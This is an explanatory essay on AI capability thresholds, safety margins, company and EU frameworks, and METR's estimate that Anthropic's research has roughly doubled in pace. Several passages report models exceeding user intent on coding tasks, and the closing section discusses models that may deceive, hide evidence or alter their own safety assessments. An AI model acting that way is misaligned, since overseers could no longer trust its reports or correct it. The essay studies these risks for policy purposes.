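A model can do very well on a virology exam and still be of little use to someone who wants to make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of three models, describes severe harm as the result of a chain of successful steps. Suppose an attack has five steps and a criminal group has a 50% chance of completing each one, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model answers questions about one step and raises the chance of completing it to 95%, the overall chance rises only to about 6%. An agent that can help carry out every step, and raises each chance to 80%, increases the overall chance to about 33%.

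An agent can also notice that a step has failed and try another way, which exam questions don't test. It can work all night, and its user can run many copies. Tests of open-ended action are therefore more relevant than tests of knowledge to most of the severe threats.

A model's knowledge still matters when people can act on it themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, from design through testing to release. A model that only gives advice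 might reach the lower threshold. A high exam score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the higher one, because that threshold covers the whole project.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a company sells a repair agent that is good at finding security faults. The same skill could help somebody exploit them. To decide what to do, the company has to connect its test results to a particular danger.

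The company starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm and how. In this case, a criminal group with two programmers uses the agent to break into clinics and hold their records to ransom. A skilled human attacker would need about 40 hours for each clinic. The company then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it requires extra safeguards. It chooses a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on realistic break-ins.

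The test has to match the threat model, so the company gives the agent copies of clinic networks and the tools and budget such a group could afford. The agent's horizon in this test is 10 hours, well below the threshold.

The company also needs a *safety margin*, because the agent will improve before the next test. Suppose horizons double every four months, the company tests every three months, and its safeguards take six months to build. If the agent passes the warning level the day after a test, the safeguards won't be ready for nine months. In that time the horizon will double 2.25 times, growing by a factor of about 4.8. The company should therefore start building safeguards when the horizon reaches 40 hours ÷ 4.8, or a little over eight hours, which the agent has already passed.

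If horizons doubled every two months instead, nine months would contain 4.5 doublings, and the warning level would drop below two hours. A company that ignores a change in the pace of progress can miss its own deadline even if every test result is accurate. Measuring at a 50% success rate also understates the risk, because criminals can attack hundreds of clinics and need only a few successes.

The last step is to choose a *safeguard*. The company could train the agent to refuse such requests, add a filter, check customers' identities or offer the hacking features only to security firms. It then has to test the safeguard too. If the company can't find one that works, it can delay the release.

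OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 illustrates these steps. The company's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none reached High in AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, Sol and Terra could find weaknesses and parts of the code needed to exploit them, but they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI therefore judged them to be below Critical and released them with safeguards, including software that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it.

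Those classifications don't capture everything that matters for safety. OpenAI also found that on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it still did so rarely. A model's propensity to do this could increase without the model approaching any capability threshold.

### Thresholds in company policies and law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union all use capability to decide when a model needs extra precautions, but they define the threshold differently.

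| Framework | What puts a model over the line | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical ability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive positions, and automated research | Planned safeguards and published arguments about risk |
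| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Security and deployment measures suited to the risk |
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models' | Legal duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the company's Critical level in cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra, the model in the September announcement, was the first that OpenAI placed at this level.

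*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was already revising its rules after signs that Astra was nearing the Critical level, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

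Anthropic's policy has changed more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the world may become less safe. This is a serious argument, but every developer could use it at the same time to justify continuing. Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of other developers but can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

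Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, includes a level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, but gives no figure for "substantially". Anthropic gives a figure for its equivalent threshold, so outsiders can argue about whether Anthropic's models have reached it.

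The EU AI Act differs from all three because it is law and because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A model that is among the most advanced this year may fall behind next year without becoming less dangerous. The Act partly makes up for this by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone who knows how a developer trained its model can check that number without testing the model. But the number is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may also argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

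### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, but its tests currently focus on AI research. The worry is that AI could speed up AI development, which would bring other dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to develop safeguards.

According to the policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress has accelerated dramatically. This second condition has two parts:

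- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automating research, such that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

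"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training normally triples each year, and better algorithms make that computing three times as effective. Together they produce a ninefold gain per year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast, so doubling what researchers get done would not be enough.

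### METR's assessment

In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public version would have given readers little idea how close the company was to its own threshold of a doubling.

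METR investigated further at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, but didn't itself test the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

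The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

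METR's team wasn't unanimous, but it concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. However, Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4.

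It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

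Much larger figures for AI's effect usually concern individual productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that even this figure implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some of his colleagues disagree. In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. None of these gains translates directly into better models, because an experiment that takes ten minutes to write may still take a week to run.

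The public can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, especially if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that someone without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

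### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She mainly argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If computing power doesn't grow any faster, algorithmic progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In her simple model, labour and computing power contribute equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output through labour alone then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times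 as much.

New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. This is close to the staff polls' figure of 12, but the agreement is weak support because her estimate depends heavily on the model. Tripling output would take about 5 times as much labour if labour contributed two thirds of research output instead of half, and 27 times as much if it contributed one third.

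METR's figures don't settle whether progress had doubled, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval extends well above and below two. METR also compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was faster than the average, the recent pace would have to be higher to count as double. But Cotra's reading is reasonable, because the policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, and requires only a plausible link to automation.

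Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. In early November, it had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its November 10 filing, in which the company said it had now met the threshold. It based this decision on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the report concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

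The distinction could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires one whenever a regular Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. It isn't clear that the requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no individual model has. Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop development. The planned safeguards include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for threats, and systematic tests of Claude's propensities.

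Progress may not double again soon, even if Anthropic is right that it has already doubled. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound extremely quickly, because better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers build better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure what will happen afterwards. If progress doubled without faster growth in computing, then a shortage of computing hasn't yet stopped researchers from speeding up. But it may stop them later, when each researcher has far more ideas than the company can test.

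Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and investment.

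The following month, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report unless things changed quickly or AI helped in ways the index didn't measure. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it gives measurements, but it is older. The two companies may differ in how much they gain from AI, which would also fit METR's lower estimate for all developers.

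### The objection from deployment and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think debates like these give capability too much weight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A highly capable system without access to money, machines or networks has little power, and people decide how much power to give it. New technologies also spread slowly, because organisations have to rebuild their work around them and regulators limit their use in dangerous settings.

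Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can make a model safe by examining only the model. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same from a salesman as from a fraudster, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. An email provider, however, can see that one account is sending the same message to a million strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more emphasis on defences where the harm would occur, such as better email filters and stronger network security. These also protect people from models whose developers ignore safety.

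This argument holds for many harms, including the deleted hospital records, and company policies already reflect part of it. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in sensitive positions applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but it requires only a moderate capacity for acting independently and deceiving people. A company could cross that threshold just by giving an existing model more access.

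The objection is weaker when a model can use its abilities to gain power. A model at OpenAI's Critical level can break into well-protected systems, so a network's owner may not be able to keep it out. Deployment can also change much faster than defences. Thieves could copy a model overnight, and its developer could connect it to a million customers' computers in a week, but hospitals can't replace their old software that quickly. Defenders can use capability tests to learn what to prepare for.

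Research inside AI companies is an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. New models may take years to change how hospitals and banks work, but Anthropic can use one in its own research immediately, without an outside customer or regulator. If that research moves twice as fast, the company may gain power over its rivals and over governments, one of the dangers named in its policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster progress on benchmarks may still change the wider world slowly. METR also allows for this, since it measured progress on well-specified tasks and is uncertain how far that progress carries over to real work.

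The two sides disagree about how often an AI system's abilities will let it, or the people who control it, get around limits set by others. If this is rare, safety budgets should go mostly to email filters, hospital networks and rules about access, but if it is common, people need to know about the abilities before they are used against those defences.

### When "it cannot do this" stops working

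The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing. If a model can't navigate a computer network, there is no need to establish whether it would try. Anthropic accepts this kind of argument in its policy while a risk is only plausible, but expects to need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

A safety conclusion can be correct even when the argument for it is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research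 before fully automating it.

Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and the company was less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can't show that the model is below a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

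Failing every test of a dangerous capability is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the repair agent fails to break into any of 50 test clinics. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 5.8%. At that rate, a group that attacked 1,000 similar clinics would get into about 58. The result also goes out of date as models and attackers improve.

Once a developer can no longer argue convincingly that a model is unable to cause harm, it has to argue that the model won't or that something would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows a safety argument partway through this shift. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It then argues separately that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. It lists as a limitation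 that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

These backup arguments are harder to establish than inability was. Anthropic's experience with its cybersecurity tests showed that a model can have a propensity nobody thought to test for, and that a monitor can accept a model's mistaken reasoning. The arguments become harder still to establish as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may by then do much of the work behind its risk assessments, while also being good at deception and at hiding evidence. A developer in that position can't trust its test results just because the tests ran smoothly. It needs some evidence that the models being assessed couldn't have altered, such as logs they can't edit and checks by people who don't depend on the models' analysis.
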